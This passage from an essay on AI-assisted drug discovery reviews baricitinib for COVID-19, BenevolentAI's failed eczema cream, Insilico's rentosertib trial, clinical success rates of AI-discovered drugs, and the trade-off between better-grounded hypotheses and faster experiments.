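A knowledge graph might have caught the mistake about stomach acid, since it would link cimetidine to the stomach and not to breast cells. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026) describes agents that work with an automated laboratory and must stay within fixed vocabularies and logical relations. The researchers report that this structure made the workflow more coherent and reliable.

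### Baricitinib and COVID-19

The best-known hypothesis to go from a knowledge graph to patients dates from February 2020, before chatbots could write such hypotheses. Peter Richardson and colleagues, working with the London company BenevolentAI, published it as a letter in The Lancet.

They reasoned that the new coronavirus enters lung cells through endocytosis, in which a cell folds its membrane around something outside and pulls it in. An enzyme called AAK1 helps to control this process, so a drug that blocks AAK1 might keep the virus out:

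baricitinib – inhibits – AAK1 – regulates – endocytosis – admits – coronavirus

Of the 378 AAK1 inhibitors in BenevolentAI's graph, 47 were approved drugs and six blocked the enzyme strongly. Several of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects. Baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, was easier to tolerate, and its normal dose produced a high enough concentration in the blood to block AAK1. It also reduces inflammation by blocking other enzymes called Janus kinases.

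The letter specified a population, a drug, a dose, two mechanisms and an endpoint (a score that predicts death from viral pneumonia), which is nearly everything a testable hypothesis needs. Machine learning had extracted many of the graph's relations from papers, but people asked the questions, judged the side effects and wrote the hypothesis.

In the COV-BARRIER trial, investigators gave 1,525 hospital patients either baricitinib or a placebo alongside their usual care. The main endpoint was death or a need for more breathing support, which occurred in 28% of patients on baricitinib and 30% on placebo, a difference that was not significant. But 8% of the patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. This result needed confirmation because deaths were a secondary endpoint and the trial had not met its main one.

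In the much larger RECOVERY trial in Britain, which included 8,156 patients, 12% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. The benefit was smaller than in COV-BARRIER, but it was real, and the trial measured it in deaths rather than through a surrogate endpoint. In 2022, the FDA approved baricitinib for adults hospitalized with COVID-19.

A trial with survival as its endpoint can show that a drug works, but not whether it works through the path that suggested it. Baricitinib probably helped mainly by blocking the Janus kinases. Patients in these trials were already ill enough to be in hospital, when much of the damage comes from the immune system, and other drugs that calm inflammation also reduced deaths. It's unclear how much the path through AAK1 contributed. The researchers used the graph to find a good drug, but possibly for the less important of their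 two reasons.

### An eczema cream and a lung drug

BenevolentAI was less successful with BEN-2293, a cream for eczema. The company had used its platform to identify a possible target, the Trk receptors, which are cell proteins involved in both itch and inflammation. Its chemists then designed a molecule to block all three types. The mechanism was directly related to the symptoms, and the endpoints included patients' own ratings of itch.

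In April 2023 BenevolentAI reported the results of its phase 2a trial. The cream was safe, but it did not reduce itch or inflammation by a statistically significant margin compared with placebo. The company soon announced that it would cut about half its staff. As with baricitinib, no modern language model wrote the hypothesis.

The two cases came from the same company and much the same technology, so one success and one failure are weak evidence about the value of its graph. They do show why endpoints are needed, because BEN-2293 had a plausible path and a good safety record, and could have continued to look like a success if the trial had not measured itch.

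Rentosertib has done better so far. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. The company's software ranked possible targets using gene activity data and published text, and selected TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring. A generative program then helped design a molecule that blocks it. Insilico had chosen its drug candidate by early 2021, so again no chatbot proposed the idea.

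A trial in China, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Its primary endpoint was safety. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

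Existing drugs mostly slow the decline in lung capacity, so a rise would be remarkable. But the groups were very small and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, running from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 for placebo. Lung capacity is closer to what patients feel than TNIK activity is, but twelve weeks is too short to learn whether patients live longer, which a larger and longer trial could show.

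### The record by late 2026

These cases are exceptions. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (July 2026), Bilodeau wrote that few AI-discovered drugs had reached clinical trials and that it was still unclear whether AI would develop better drugs. Those that reach trials tend to do better in phase 1 than other drugs, but Bilodeau warns that the advantage may not last.

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is about the usual rate. The phase 2 figure was based on only about ten molecules. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, so AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 trials are usually the first to show whether the hypothesis about the disease was right.

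Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The drug recently failed to get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau.

The label "AI-discovered" is applied loosely to targets chosen from a graph, molecules designed by a generative program, and old drugs that somebody matched with a new disease. Work on most of the drugs in these counts began before language models could write a decent hypothesis, so their record is better evidence about graphs and molecular design than about the systems of 2026. Trials of hypotheses written by language models will take years to produce results.

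Tests on patients' records can come sooner. OpenScientist, a system published in Nature Medicine in November 2026, produced a survival model that researchers checked on a hidden cohort. SAGE's retrospective test lacked this safeguard. However, checking a model on a hidden cohort can't show that changing a patient's treatment because of the model would help.

### Better ideas or faster experiments?

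One response to how few hypotheses are properly tested is to make testing easier. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can check a proposed solution almost as soon as it is generated, at almost no cost. AI systems in mathematics can therefore try enormous numbers of ideas and learn from each. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. Marinka Zitnik also helped build the knowledge graph PrimeKG, so she does not dismiss graphs.

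They want a closed loop, in which a system proposes a hypothesis, receives the result of an experiment and revises the hypothesis. They write that such loops are still "often anecdotal", and Pham and Hy found one in only one of their 109 systems. Robin's second round, which led to ripasudil, and GPT-4's second set of drug pairs are examples of short loops. In both, the model stayed close to what had already worked.

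The other response is to propose fewer bad hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues argue that Co-Scientist does this, finding drug combinations without large-scale laboratory screening. Supporters of knowledge graphs could make the same argument for hypotheses based on a well-supported path in a graph.

A simple formula shows how the two responses fit together:

average cost of a true finding = cost of one test / (share of hypotheses that are true × power)

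Suppose that 1% of a system's hypotheses are true, a cell test costs $500, and the test detects a true effect 80% of the time. A laboratory then needs 125 tests, costing $62,500, for each true finding. If grounding multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 3.2, as TruthHypo's estimate suggested for GPT-4o, about 3.1% of the hypotheses are true. The laboratory then needs about 40 tests, costing $20,000. A robot that cut the cost of each test to a third would save about as much.

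For cell experiments, either approach works, and they work better together. The formula leaves out the cost of following up false positives, which adds to the case for better hypotheses. Grounding matters more than speed in clinical trials because there is a limit to how fast they can go. If a quarter of the hypotheses that reach phase 2 are true, a company needs five trials on average to find one that works, at the same power. Tripling the odds raises the share to a half and cuts the number of trials to two and a half. The evidence on genetic support suggests that the right kind of grounding can improve the odds by about this much.

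Grounding can draw only on existing records, and experiments supply what those records lack. Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to run while an AI system keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would include the failure of pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate on leukaemia cells, so the next system to suggest either drug could look it up.
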